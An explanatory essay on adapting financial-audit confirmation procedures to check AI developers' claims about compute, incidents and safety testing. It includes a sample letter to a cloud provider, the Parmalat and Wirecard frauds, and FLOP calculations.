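# Third-party confirmation of AI developers' claims about compute, incidents and safety testing, and what an unanswered request is worth

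## What outside confirmation is and which claims it can test

Outside confirmation is an audit procedure in which an auditor checks a company's claim by writing directly to someone outside the company who knows the facts. Financial auditors routinely use it to check bank balances and customers' debts. Its use on AI developers, the companies that train large AI models, is recent and based largely on analogy with financial audits.

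Suppose a developer announces that on 1 March it paused a large training run, the computation that produces a new model. The developer rents its chips from a cloud provider. An auditor could ask the developer for its job logs, but the developer wrote those logs, so they wouldn't be outside confirmation. The auditor instead asks the cloud provider whether the chips reserved for the developer went idle on 1 March and stayed idle. A yes supports the claim, but less than it may seem to, because the developer could have moved the run to another provider.

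The example is invented, but the problem is current. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify the slowdown. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors would have to confirm whether a slowdown is real, although no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit.

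### The vocabulary

The settled definitions come from *AS 2310* (2023), the confirmation standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The Board wrote the standard for financial statements, so every AI example below applies it by analogy.

A *confirmation request* is a written question that the auditor sends directly to an outside party about a specific fact the developer has asserted. The person or organisation that receives it is the *confirming party*, which in the example is the cloud provider.

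A *positive request* asks the confirming party to reply whether or not it agrees with the claim, while a *negative request* asks for a reply only if it disagrees. The PCAOB treats negative requests as much weaker evidence and does not accept them on their own, since an auditor who gets no reply cannot tell whether the recipient agreed or never opened the letter. It allows them alongside other tests in situations such as a large population of small, similar items. A negative request would be a poor fit for a paused training run, which is a single large item.

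An *exception* is a reply that differs from what the developer told the auditor, for instance that the chips ran until 9 March. A *non-response* can be silence, a request returned undelivered, a letter in which the party says it cannot or will not answer, or an answer given only orally. If an account manager at the cloud provider says over the telephone that the chips were idle, that is a non-response in the PCAOB's terms. None of these outcomes shows by itself that the claim is false.

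### What sets it apart from other audit work

Most checks on AI developers fall under what the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls third-party assessment, a loose group of practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. Confirmation is one narrow type, distinguished by the source of its evidence.

When an auditor inspects records, the evidence comes from the developer's files. If the developer hands over a cloud provider's invoice, an outsider wrote it, but it still reached the auditor through the company whose claim is in question. In an interview, the evidence is the word of the developer's staff, which can be essential for understanding the documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all,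 because having a million documents can leave them as helpless as having none. When an auditor tests a model, the auditor produces the evidence, but it shows only how the model behaves now, not whether a cluster stood idle in March.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists "confirmation" as one of three functions of outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It means that an assessor re-runs the developer's own evaluations, reviews their method, or examines the reasoning from results to safety conclusions. This work is useful, and replication can expose errors in the original tests, but the assessor still relies on the developer's model and documents, and nobody consults an independent holder of the facts. The term can therefore mislead, because a developer that reports "third-party confirmation" of its safety results may well mean confirmation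 in the Forum's sense.

### When an outsider's word counts for more

The PCAOB holds that evidence from a knowledgeable external source is generally more reliable than evidence from only inside the company. This reasoning applies fairly easily to AI, because a developer wants others to believe its claim and controls the records that would support it. A cloud provider keeps usage records to bill its customers, and would need a motive to falsify them for a customer's benefit.

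The words "generally" and "knowledgeable" matter here because an outside party may know only part of what a claim covers. A cloud provider can know how many chips a customer held and for how long without knowing what they were computing, so it is well placed to confirm that chips were idle but poorly placed to confirm the purpose of a run. A breached organisation may know that somebody entered its systems without knowing that the intruder was an AI agent under test.

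An outsider can also depend on the developer. The PCAOB requires auditors to consider what they know about a confirming party's motives and freedom from bias, because some parties have incentives or face pressure to give inaccurate replies. If no suitable party exists, the auditor must use an alternative procedure, meaning another test of the same fact. Dependence is a current concern with the organisations that test AI models, many of which are small nonprofits. A CNBC report of October 2026, reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), says it is unsettled who should fund them, what access they will get and whom they will report to. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among a developer's employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

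A testing partner may also know the answer to an auditor's question but be barred by contract from giving it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant access to non-public information through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but would not let it redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

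These weaknesses have different effects. A dependent party may confidently confirm a false claim, which is worse for the auditor than no reply. A party that doesn't know the answer or is keeping it secret, if honest about this, tends to give no response or answer a narrower question than the one in the letter.

### Four kinds of claim

Whether a confirmation request can settle a claim depends a good deal on what the claim asserts. The PCAOB's examples of what confirmation can test include existence (cash in a bank), occurrence (a sale) and completeness (no debts missing from the books). They don't list size separately, but auditors often ask about amounts, and for AI developers size deserves its own row in the table. The claims in the table are invented.

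| What the claim asserts | Compute | Incidents | Safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something exists | "We have a reserved cluster at this provider." | "The affected company holds our written incident notice." | "An outside laboratory holds a signed report on this model." |
| Something occurred | "We paused the run on 1 March." | "We told the affected company within two days." | "The laboratory tested the model before release." |
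| How large it was | "The run used 5 million accelerator-hours." | "The intrusion reached 15 of its machines." | "The testers had six weeks and ran 400 tasks." |
| Nothing was left out | "We had no other large run anywhere." | "These are all our incidents." | "These are all the outside test results we received." |

An accelerator-hour is one AI chip allocated for one hour, the unit in which a cloud provider can usually report use.

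For each claim in the first two rows, a particular outsider should know the answer, and the auditor can send that outsider a question that takes only a short reply. Claims about size are somewhat harder to check because the developer and the provider may count differently. For example, the developer may leave out failed jobs that the provider billed. The auditor still has one party to ask and one number to compare.

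A completeness claim gives the auditor no such lead. Suppose a developer states that all its training for the year took 40 million accelerator-hours, 25 million at provider A and 15 million at provider B. Both providers truthfully confirm their figures, but the developer also used 30 million accelerator-hours at provider C, so its total should have been 70 million. The auditor checked A and B properly but missed C because it wrote only to the providers the developer had listed.

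Accountants count completeness among the things they can confirm because a lender knows about a loan that the borrower has kept off its books, and will report it if the auditor thinks to write. The method works only as far as the auditor can list, without the developer's help, everyone who might know about a missing item. Such a list is at least conceivable for compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes large-scale computing as physically detectable and notes that only a small number of companies have the resources to develop the most capable models. It also warns that developers can get around some forms of hardware-based verification by renting data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions, which would also get around a set of confirmation letters. For incidents, the list of possible victims is open-ended, and some victims do not know that they are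 victims. Testing falls somewhere between, since the auditor can write to the known evaluators but may never hear of a consultant who produced one bad result under a confidentiality agreement.

Internal records cannot establish a completeness claim either, because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out, an unlogged action leaves no gap in the log. The paper proposes that every external action of an AI system pass through a single control point that records the action before carrying it out, so that no unrecorded route exists. The UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses a similar arrangement for compute, in which developers would give notice of a large training run and cloud providers would verify the notice before releasing the chips. An auditor cannot create either arrangement by writing letters after the event.

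An auditor can narrow a completeness claim to one that a single outsider can check. No single outsider can confirm that a developer had no other large run anywhere, but a provider can check its own records to see whether the developer used any of its other chips between March and June.

### How much an auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most advanced developers. At higher levels, the auditor accepts less on the developer's word and the audit costs more. Very rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels.

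| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor still takes on trust | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months with one system, mostly by querying it from outside; some documents and interviews | Most of the company's statements, largely at face value | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of deeper access, internal records, interviews across several functions | That the sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
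| AAL-3, high | Years of continuous monitoring, full access to models, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification down to the hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has found a wholly new evasion technique or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

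They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically and organisationally feasible, and both later dates assume that significant investment begins soon.

At AAL-1 and AAL-2 an audit cannot detect undisclosed training runs, which limits what it can confirm about the paused run. AAL-2 gives the auditor the developer's compute allocation records, but Brundage and colleagues expect that at the lower levels auditors will probably have to take claims about compute use on trust, because checking how a company has used all its computing power is technically hard. AAL-3 is the first level at which they expect an auditor to catch an undisclosed major run, provided the accounting of compute is good enough.

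A letter to the cloud provider looks like an inexpensive partial remedy at AAL-1 and AAL-2, where the gap is widest. This proposal is an inference from financial auditing and does not appear in Brundage and colleagues' account of the levels. The methods they list there rely on the developer's systems, records and staff, on the auditor's own tests, and, at the top of the scale, on hardware checks and whistleblower bounties. A letter would not turn an AAL-2 audit into an AAL-3 one, because the auditor can write only to the providers it knows about.

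### What AI audit standards require

A limited search found no AI audit standard or guideline that prescribes direct confirmation with outside parties. The search did not cover ISO/IEC 42006 (requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems), AIUC-1 (a certification scheme for AI agents), general assurance standards, or US state audit laws. Any of these may contain such a rule.

Existing guidance points auditors towards the developer. Under the audit and application security controls in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the auditor reviews policies, interviews engineers and obtains existing attestation reports, which are other auditors' reports on the company's controls. In one step that addresses completeness, the auditor obtains an inventory of all models developed or modified in the period and cross-checks it against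 training job logs, architecture repositories and deployment pipelines. This will catch a careless omission but miss a run that the developer kept out of all those systems, which a request to the cloud provider might find.

Other procedures besides confirmation also lack rules. The Frontier Model Forum stated in August 2025 that prescribed standards for third-party assessment did not exist. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing integrated AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification and that over half specified no explicit auditor role. More than 66% of the audits it covered were concepts or proposals, so these figures are better evidence about a young literature than about working auditors.

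Developers themselves have also promised only narrow outside checks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic had committed to roughly annual outside reviews of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI had committed to outside validation of its security controls, but not to an audit of whether it followed its framework. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, went furthest by committing to annual external audits of compliance. Some developers have changed their policies since then.

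The comparison with accountancy is still popular. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*). In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that calls for each company to work with an external auditor or evaluator. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no detailed technical standards for what the auditor must test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the accord does leave out both definitions. The signatories later agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026,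 according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Under the accord, whether anyone writes to a cloud provider depends on those auditors and the terms they can negotiate.

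## How a confirmation request is designed, sent and checked

An auditor who writes to a cloud provider can borrow a procedure that American accountants made compulsory for customers' debts in 1939. The company McKesson & Robbins had reported false inventories and customer debts, and its auditors missed the fraud because they did not write to the customers. The PCAOB (2023) traces the rule to that case in the release that adopted its current standard, AS 2310, which applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

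### Choosing the fact and the person to ask

The PCAOB expects the auditor to begin by identifying the information the outside party should verify or supply. If a developer says it paused a training run on 1 March, the auditor has to restate the claim in terms of chips and dates before writing to the cloud provider, because the provider's records may not show what the chips were computing.

The auditor can also use the letter to ask about matters the company has not mentioned. An auditor who writes to a bank about cash should also consider asking about credit lines and guarantees. If a complex or unusual transaction carries a significant risk, the auditor should consider confirming its terms, including any side agreement the auditor has reason to suspect. Similarly, an auditor could ask a testing laboratory whether an agreement with the developer limited what the laboratory could report.

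The request must go to someone who knows the answer. If the auditor suspects fraud, the PCAOB suggests addressing it to a specific person at the confirming organisation. At a cloud provider, that would probably be someone in charge of metering or billing records rather than an account manager, who may know the customer well but lack exact figures, and may earn commission on the customer's spending.

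Bias in the confirming party is a concern for compute claims, because Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, and all three rent computing power to the developer they invested in. A provider with a stake can still confirm the total, but the stake is a good reason to ask for the underlying usage records too.

The auditor must also consider whether the party is willing to reply, which often depends on the developer's consent. The AUASB's *ASA 505 External Confirmations* (2018), an Australian standard that conforms to the international standard ISA 505, warns that some parties will reply only if the request shows that the company under audit has authorised it. A cloud provider with a confidentiality clause in its customer contract is very likely to be such a party.

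A developer may refuse to let the auditor send a request. Under ISA 505 the auditor must then ask for the reasons, look for evidence that they are valid, and reconsider the risk of fraud. Companies commonly say that a badly timed letter could upset a legal dispute or negotiation. We would expect the same reason from a developer whose AI agent has broken into another company's systems, and it may be true, but the auditor still has to check it. AS 2310 itself contains no equivalent rule.

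### Leaving the figure blank

A positive request can state the developer's figure and ask whether the party agrees, or it can leave the figure blank for the party to fill in. Auditors call the second kind a blank request.

If a confirmation request states the figure, the recipient can agree with it without looking anything up. A busy employee who receives a letter saying "our client used 4.9 million accelerator-hours; please tick to confirm" may tick the box because the number looks about right, or because a good customer supplied it. The auditor then has a signed confirmation that adds nothing to the developer's own claim. To answer a request that leaves the figure blank, the employee has to check the records, and a match with the developer's number is then unlikely to be a coincidence.

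Blank requests get fewer replies because, according to both the PCAOB and the AUASB, they take more effort to answer. The PCAOB adds that the auditor may then have to perform alternative procedures on more items. Neither body quantifies the effect in its standard.

For a bank with thousands of borrowers, the replies lost by using a blank form could be a serious problem. An auditor of an AI developer would more likely send a few letters about large items and could follow up on each one, so the blank form seems better. The request should still specify the cluster, dates and unit the auditor means, and leave only the answer blank.

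The developer can also defeat a blank request by telling the provider what number to write, for example by repeating the claimed figure in the consent letter. The letter should therefore authorise disclosure without mentioning the amount.

### Why silence cannot carry a negative request

Suppose an auditor sends negative requests to 50 companies that a developer says it has warned about a security flaw, and none replies. All 50 may have received the warning, or the requests may be unread in their junk-mail folders. Because the auditor can't tell which, the PCAOB never accepts negative requests on their own.

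This is stricter than the Board's previous rule. As the PCAOB describes it, the old standard let auditors use negative requests to reduce risk to an acceptable level when the assessed risk was low, there were many small balances, and the auditor had no reason to think recipients would ignore the requests. It required auditors only to consider adding other tests.

ISA 505 still lets negative requests stand as the only direct test of a claim if four conditions all hold:

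- The auditor has assessed the risk of a material error as low and has evidence that the company's relevant controls work.
- The items are numerous, small and alike.
- The auditor expects very few exceptions.
- The auditor knows of nothing that would lead recipients to disregard the request.

Most claims by AI developers would fail the first condition, since few outsiders have tested the controls behind them. The letters to the 50 warned companies might meet the second condition, but it is doubtful that they meet the fourth, because people often ignore unsolicited e-mail about security.

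The United Kingdom has gone furthest by banning negative requests. Its audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), announced the ban in October 2023 when it published the revised standard (FRC, 2023). The FRC's *External Confirmations (Feedback Statement and Impact Assessment)* (2023) explains that auditors in enforcement cases had relied on negative requests when a reply was unlikely even if something was wrong. All nine respondents to the FRC's consultation agreed with the ban. One of them, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), expected little effect in most cases because British auditors seldom used such requests (ICAEW, *FRC Consultation on ISA (UK) 505 (Revised), External Confirmations*, 2023). The ban does not cover letters between companies in the same group, which the FRC does not regard as external.

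Ireland's regulator, the IAASA, has adopted the same prohibition. New conditions on negative requests will apply to American audits done under the rules of the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, for periods ending on or after 15 December 2028, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA updates audit standards related to external confirmations*.

| Standard | Negative requests | Auditor looks up the outside party's data directly |
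|---|---|---|
| AS 2310, US listed companies | Only alongside other tests | Accepted for cash and customers' debts, as a substitute for confirmation |
| ISA 505, international | Can stand alone if all four conditions hold | Absent from the definition, which requires a written response |
| ISA (UK) 505, United Kingdom | Banned | Counts as confirmation |

The international row may change because the IAASB is revising ISA 505. The board discussed a first full draft in September 2026. Its *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) schedules a review of the consultation draft for December 2026 and, if the board approves the draft, the start of public consultation for February 2027. The British text is more settled. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 505* (2025) lists the 2023 revision, with updates of October 2025, as the current edition.

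Direct access could be useful for AI audits. A cloud provider could give the auditor a read-only login to its usage records instead of sending a letter. The FRC does not count merely watching the company's staff open the account as confirmation, though it may help as an alternative procedure. The FRC's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023) also warns that a software interface may show that a figure is accurate without showing that it is complete. For instance, a login to one customer account would show every hour charged to that account but none charged to a second account in a subsidiary's name.

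### Keeping the company out of the exchange

Once the question is ready, the auditor's main concern is to prevent anyone from intercepting or altering the request or the reply. The PCAOB requires the auditor personally to select the items, send the requests and receive the replies, though a company's internal auditors may assist with other parts of the process. In an AI audit, the developer's staff could explain which cluster is which, but they shouldn't send the request or collect the reply.

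Under ISA 505, making sure that requests are properly addressed includes testing at least some of the addresses before the requests are sent. This matters most when the company has supplied the contact list, since a dishonest company could list an accomplice or a mailbox it controls. An auditor can look up the provider's switchboard number independently, then call and ask whether the named person works there.

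If the confirming party sends its reply to the developer, who forwards it to the auditor, the auditor has to ask the confirming party to send it again directly. If the second copy never arrives, the PCAOB treats the case as a non-response, even though the auditor has the forwarded reply on file.

Many auditors now send requests through an intermediary, typically an electronic platform that carries messages between the auditor and the confirming party. Appendix B of AS 2310 sets out what the auditor must examine before relying on one:

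1. The auditor finds out what controls the intermediary has against interception and alteration.
2. The auditor determines whether those controls are well designed and actually work. If the tests took place some months earlier, the auditor has to consider whether they need updating.
3. The auditor looks for any relationship, such as ownership, finance or a contractual right, that would let the company override the controls.

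The auditor must not use the intermediary if the company could override the controls, or if the controls are inadequate and the auditor cannot address the risk through other tests that go beyond asking questions. The auditor must then send the request without the intermediary or, if that isn't possible, use alternative procedures. A portal on which the developer has administrator rights would fail the third check, however good its encryption.

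When the reply comes, the auditor checks whether it is genuine. The PCAOB treats it as a warning sign if the reply comes from a different address, doesn't identify the sender, or has no copy of the request or other indication that it answers the auditor's letter. The AUASB suggests telephoning the party to ask whether it sent the message, though a call cannot replace a written reply.

A cloud provider's lawyers may well add a disclaimer to its reply. Under ISA 505, restrictive wording doesn't necessarily make a reply unreliable. A disclaimer that only refuses liability to anyone who relies on the letter doesn't weaken the figures as evidence, but one that says the figures may be incomplete makes them much less useful to the auditor.

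### Parmalat and Wirecard

Two European frauds show what happens when an auditor loses control of this exchange. Neither audit was subject to the current version of AS 2310, but the crucial step in both was confirming that money was in a bank, one of the most routine tasks auditors have.

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, claimed that its Cayman Islands subsidiary Bonlat held €3.95 billion (about $4.9 billion) in an account at Bank of America in New York at the end of 2002. Bonlat's auditor, the Italian member firm of the international accounting network Grant Thornton, wrote to the bank for confirmation. In March 2003 the auditor received a letter on the bank's letterhead confirming the balance, accepted it and approved Bonlat's accounts. Deloitte, which audited the whole group, relied on Grant Thornton's work for the subsidiary.

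The letter was forged and the account did not exist. Bank of America disowned the letter in December 2003. Parmalat announced this on 19 December and entered insolvency proceedings within days. Grant Thornton said it was also a victim of the deception, and its international network expelled the Italian firm in January 2004.

The auditor asked the right party about the right fact, since no one was better placed than the bank to say whether the account existed, but it did not keep control of the exchange. Press accounts say that the request went out through Parmalat's own mail, which would have let the company intercept it and write the answer. Even if that detail is wrong, the auditor accepted a letter that the bank had never sent, and calling the bank on an independently found number would probably have exposed it. An auditor who takes a cloud provider's e-mail address from the developer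 and never checks it is in much the same position.

EY, the auditor of the German payments company Wirecard, made its mistake at an earlier step, when it chose whom to ask. Wirecard said that a trustee held large sums from its Asian business in trust accounts. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that, in its audits for 2016 to 2018, EY had not directly asked the Singapore bank OCBC about accounts that supposedly contained up to €1 billion. According to the newspaper, EY had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

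By the 2019 audit, Wirecard had a new trustee, and the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands. Both banks told EY that the documents for these accounts were false, and EY declined to sign off Wirecard's financial statements. On 18 June 2020 Wirecard announced that its auditor could not confirm €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet. Four days later it said the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency. EY described the affair as an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies.

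EY's reliance on the trustee was less absurd than it looks in hindsight, because he was outside the company and seemed to know the facts. But he depended on Wirecard for the business, and a trustee can only say what a bank ought to be holding, while the bank has the records. In an AI audit, the trustee's counterpart would be a reseller that rents chips from a data-centre operator and lets them to the developer. A letter from the reseller is useful, but the auditor should also write to the operator that runs the machines.

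Both cases are famous because the sums were enormous. They can't show how often auditors make such mistakes, but they are not isolated. The PCAOB's stated reasons for rewriting the standard in 2023 included problems its inspectors kept finding and enforcement actions over failures such as losing control of the confirmation process.

### A request to a cloud provider

Suppose the developer in the first section, which says it paused a training run on 1 March 2026, also told the auditor that the run began on 10 January, used 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips at Provider A throughout, and stopped at 00:00 on 1 March. The run would have lasted 50 days, or 1,200 hours, so the claim implies 4,096 × 1,200 = 4,915,200 accelerator-hours before the pause and none on that cluster in March. The auditor leaves both figures out of the letter. All names and details are invented, and the letter might read as follows.

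> To: Head of Metering and Billing Records, Provider A
>
> From: Audit Firm Y, auditor of Developer X
>
> Date: 12 October 2026
>
> We are checking statements that Developer X has made about its use of your training cluster TC-7. Please answer these questions from your own records, without asking Developer X for the figures.
>
> 1. How many Nvidia H100 accelerator-hours did you allocate to Developer X on TC-7 from 00:00 UTC on 10 January 2026 to 00:00 UTC on 1 March 2026?
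>
> 2. How many did you allocate to it on TC-7 from 00:00 UTC on 1 March 2026 to 00:00 UTC on 1 April 2026?
>
> 3. Did Developer X use any other AI chips of yours during the period in question 2? If so, please give the chip type and the accelerator-hours.
>
> Count one accelerator-hour for each hour that you allocated one chip to a running machine, whatever the machine was computing. Include failed and restarted jobs. Exclude time when Developer X had reserved a chip but had no machine running on it. If your records do not separate running time from reserved time, please tell us and give the reserved time.
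>
> We enclose Developer X's signed consent for you to give us this information. You can verify it with the legal contact in your own customer file.
>
> Please reply in writing by 2 November 2026, directly to the Confirmations Desk, Audit Firm Y, 12 Example Street, London, and not through Developer X. Give your name, your position and the records you used, and enclose a copy of this letter. If you cannot answer a question, please tell us which one and why.

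Most of the wording is meant to prevent honest mistakes. A customer may pay for reserved chips that sit idle, so a provider that counted reservations could report heavy use in March and appear to contradict a developer that had told the truth. Question 3 asks about everything the provider rents to the customer, not just one cluster, so the answer would reveal a run moved to another of the provider's clusters but not one moved to a different provider.

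The auditor also asks the provider to explain any unanswered question, because otherwise the auditor would have to guess the reason. If the provider replies that its contract covers the cluster but not the other chips, the auditor knows to seek a wider consent.

Now compare a letter that an auditor in a hurry might send:

> We are auditing Developer X. Please confirm that it paused its frontier training run this spring and that its compute use was in line with its public statements.

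An honest provider could not answer this letter. It may not know which jobs made up the "frontier training run", and "this spring" could mean several different months. The letter gives no unit for "compute use", and the provider would have to find the public statements itself before comparing anything with them. No consent is enclosed, so answering might breach the customer's contract, and there is no deadline or address for the reply. A careful employee would pass the letter to the legal department, which might well never answer it. It would be worse if a careless employee wrote back "confirmed", because the auditor would then have a signed statement that nobody had checked.

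### Reading the figures that come back

Several replies to the model letter are possible, and the arithmetic helps to tell them apart.

| Accelerator-hours before 1 March | Accelerator-hours in March | What the figures suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 4,915,200 | 0 | The reply agrees with the developer on this cluster. |
| 5,222,400 | 0 | The extra 307,200 hours equal 256 chips running for the whole 50 days, perhaps spares that the developer left out. |
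| 4,915,200 | 884,736 | All 4,096 chips ran for nine more days, which contradicts the claimed pause. |
| 4,915,200 | 3,047,424 | All 4,096 chips count for every hour of March. Either the run never stopped or the provider counted reserved time. |

Every row except the first is an exception, and the PCAOB requires the auditor to decide whether each exception indicates a misstatement, a weakness in the company's controls, or both. The 256 extra chips might be harmless spares, or they might show that the developer's internal count misses 6% of the computing power it uses, which would matter for every other compute figure it publishes.

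According to the PCAOB, evaluating an exception generally involves examining external information, so the auditor can't resolve one just by asking the developer and writing down the explanation. For the spare chips, the external information could be the provider's breakdown by machine or the original order. For the last row, the auditor could write to the provider again and ask whether any machine was running on the cluster after 1 March.

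The FRC found that some British auditors had not looked into exceptions enough, so the revised UK standard adds instructions to consider whether an exception signals a higher risk of fraud or a weakness in the company's controls, and how any further test would produce enough evidence. AS 2310 also requires the auditor to consider exceptions together. One provider that reports 3% more use than the developer did may count differently, but if five providers all report more, that would suggest the developer is understating its total.

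## Confirming claims about compute

A cloud provider that answers the model letter will report usage in accelerator-hours, because it charges for chips and time. Developers usually make claims about compute in other terms, for example that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, or that a fixed share of their chips went to safety research. The auditor has to work out how much of such a claim an outsider's records can support and find other evidence for the rest.

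### Who holds which records

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, studied what cloud companies record, drawing partly on interviews with six commercial providers. Providers already record the customer's identity, the hardware requested and the hours used for billing. They also monitor power draw and the traffic between machines to keep their clusters running properly, and some record how heavily individual chips are used. They do not normally keep or inspect the customer's code, data or training settings.

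Heim and colleagues consider billing data very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter, whereas a customer could disguise a job's power and network patterns, probably with some loss of speed. The best questions to ask a provider are therefore about chips, hours and dates. Even these questions need careful definitions, because no major provider publishes exactly how it measures and invoices use.

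The first row of the table follows Heim and colleagues. The other rows are inferences from what each business has to record to charge its customers.

| Party | What it can usually confirm | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Chips allocated, hours billed, start and end dates | The purpose of a job, and anything the developer runs elsewhere |
| Chip supplier | Type and number of chips delivered to a buyer, with dates | Whether the buyer resold them, stored them or switched them on |
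| Data-centre operator | Which customer occupies which space, and how much power its machines draw | What the machines compute |
| Electricity utility | Energy delivered to a site over time | How the site divided it among tenants, chips and cooling |

A supplier may know only who first bought its chips. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server builders, so the auditor may also have to write to the server builder to learn where the chips went.

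Power records are most useful for large changes. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 20,000 of them need roughly 14 megawatts before cooling. If a developer says a site of this size went idle and the utility's meter shows no drop, the auditor has good reason to ask who was using the electricity. Heim and colleagues warn that a chip's power draw does not rise in proportion to the arithmetic it performs, so a meter reading is better evidence that chips were running than of how many operations they carried out.

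### Why the purpose of a job stays hidden

A customer that held 20,000 chips throughout June could have received the same bill whether it trained one large model, trained several small ones or ran a chatbot for the public.

The provider can sometimes make an informed guess about what kind of job is running. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between machines and little internet traffic. Researchers have trained software to recognise jobs from such signals. On a collection of over 3,000 jobs, the software distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy.

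That result may not hold in a commercial cloud. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and none of the customers was trying to hide anything. Heim and colleagues also note that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. If a provider tells an auditor that a load "looked like training", the auditor should record this as the provider's opinion, separately from the billed hours.

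Encryption makes it even harder to see what the compute is used for. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, describes two protections that Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer. Customers can encrypt stored data with keys that the provider does not hold, and they can use confidential computing, in which the hardware processes data inside a protected area that the cloud operator cannot read. Neither protection hides how many machines the customer is using, since the provider still has to assign them and bill for them. Encryption therefore has almost no effect on an audit of accelerator-hours alone.

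Contracts also limit what a cloud provider can confirm. As Lu summarises the terms, Amazon will not access or use customer content without the customer's consent, and discloses it only when the law or a binding order requires. Microsoft denies its staff access by default. Google's terms are looser and let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. These promises mainly protect content, but a provider may well treat usage totals as confidential too, because a rival could infer from them how large a customer's next model could be. The developer's consent removes that obstacle, but the provider can still confirm only what it has information about.

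Privacy law is a smaller obstacle to a request for totals. European data protection law covers information about identifiable people, such as a list of the engineers who started each job. It generally would not cover a company's total accelerator-hours, so an auditor who needs only that total should not ask for the list.

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches restricts the government, not a private auditor who writes to a provider with the customer's consent. Constitutional questions arise when the government compels an answer. Lu argues that it can probably require providers to report objective figures such as processing power and training time, but thinks it would have a much weaker legal case for demanding encrypted content or making providers build tools to decrypt it. Courts have not settled whether customers have a reasonable expectation of privacy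 in data stored in the cloud.

### From accelerator-hours to operations

To turn a provider's answer into an amount of training compute, the auditor needs the following formula:

> total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

The peak rate is the chip's theoretical maximum speed at arithmetic. Utilisation is the share of that peak the job achieved, which is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

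Suppose a developer says a training run stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. That was the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The provider confirms that the developer had 20,000 H100 chips for 90 days, which comes to 20,000 × 90 × 24 = 43.2 million accelerator-hours.

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds. If the 20,000 chips had run at full rated speed throughout, the total would be 20,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 7,776,000, or about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, it would be about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

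| Utilisation | Total FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic | Total FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 9.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 65% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 100% | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

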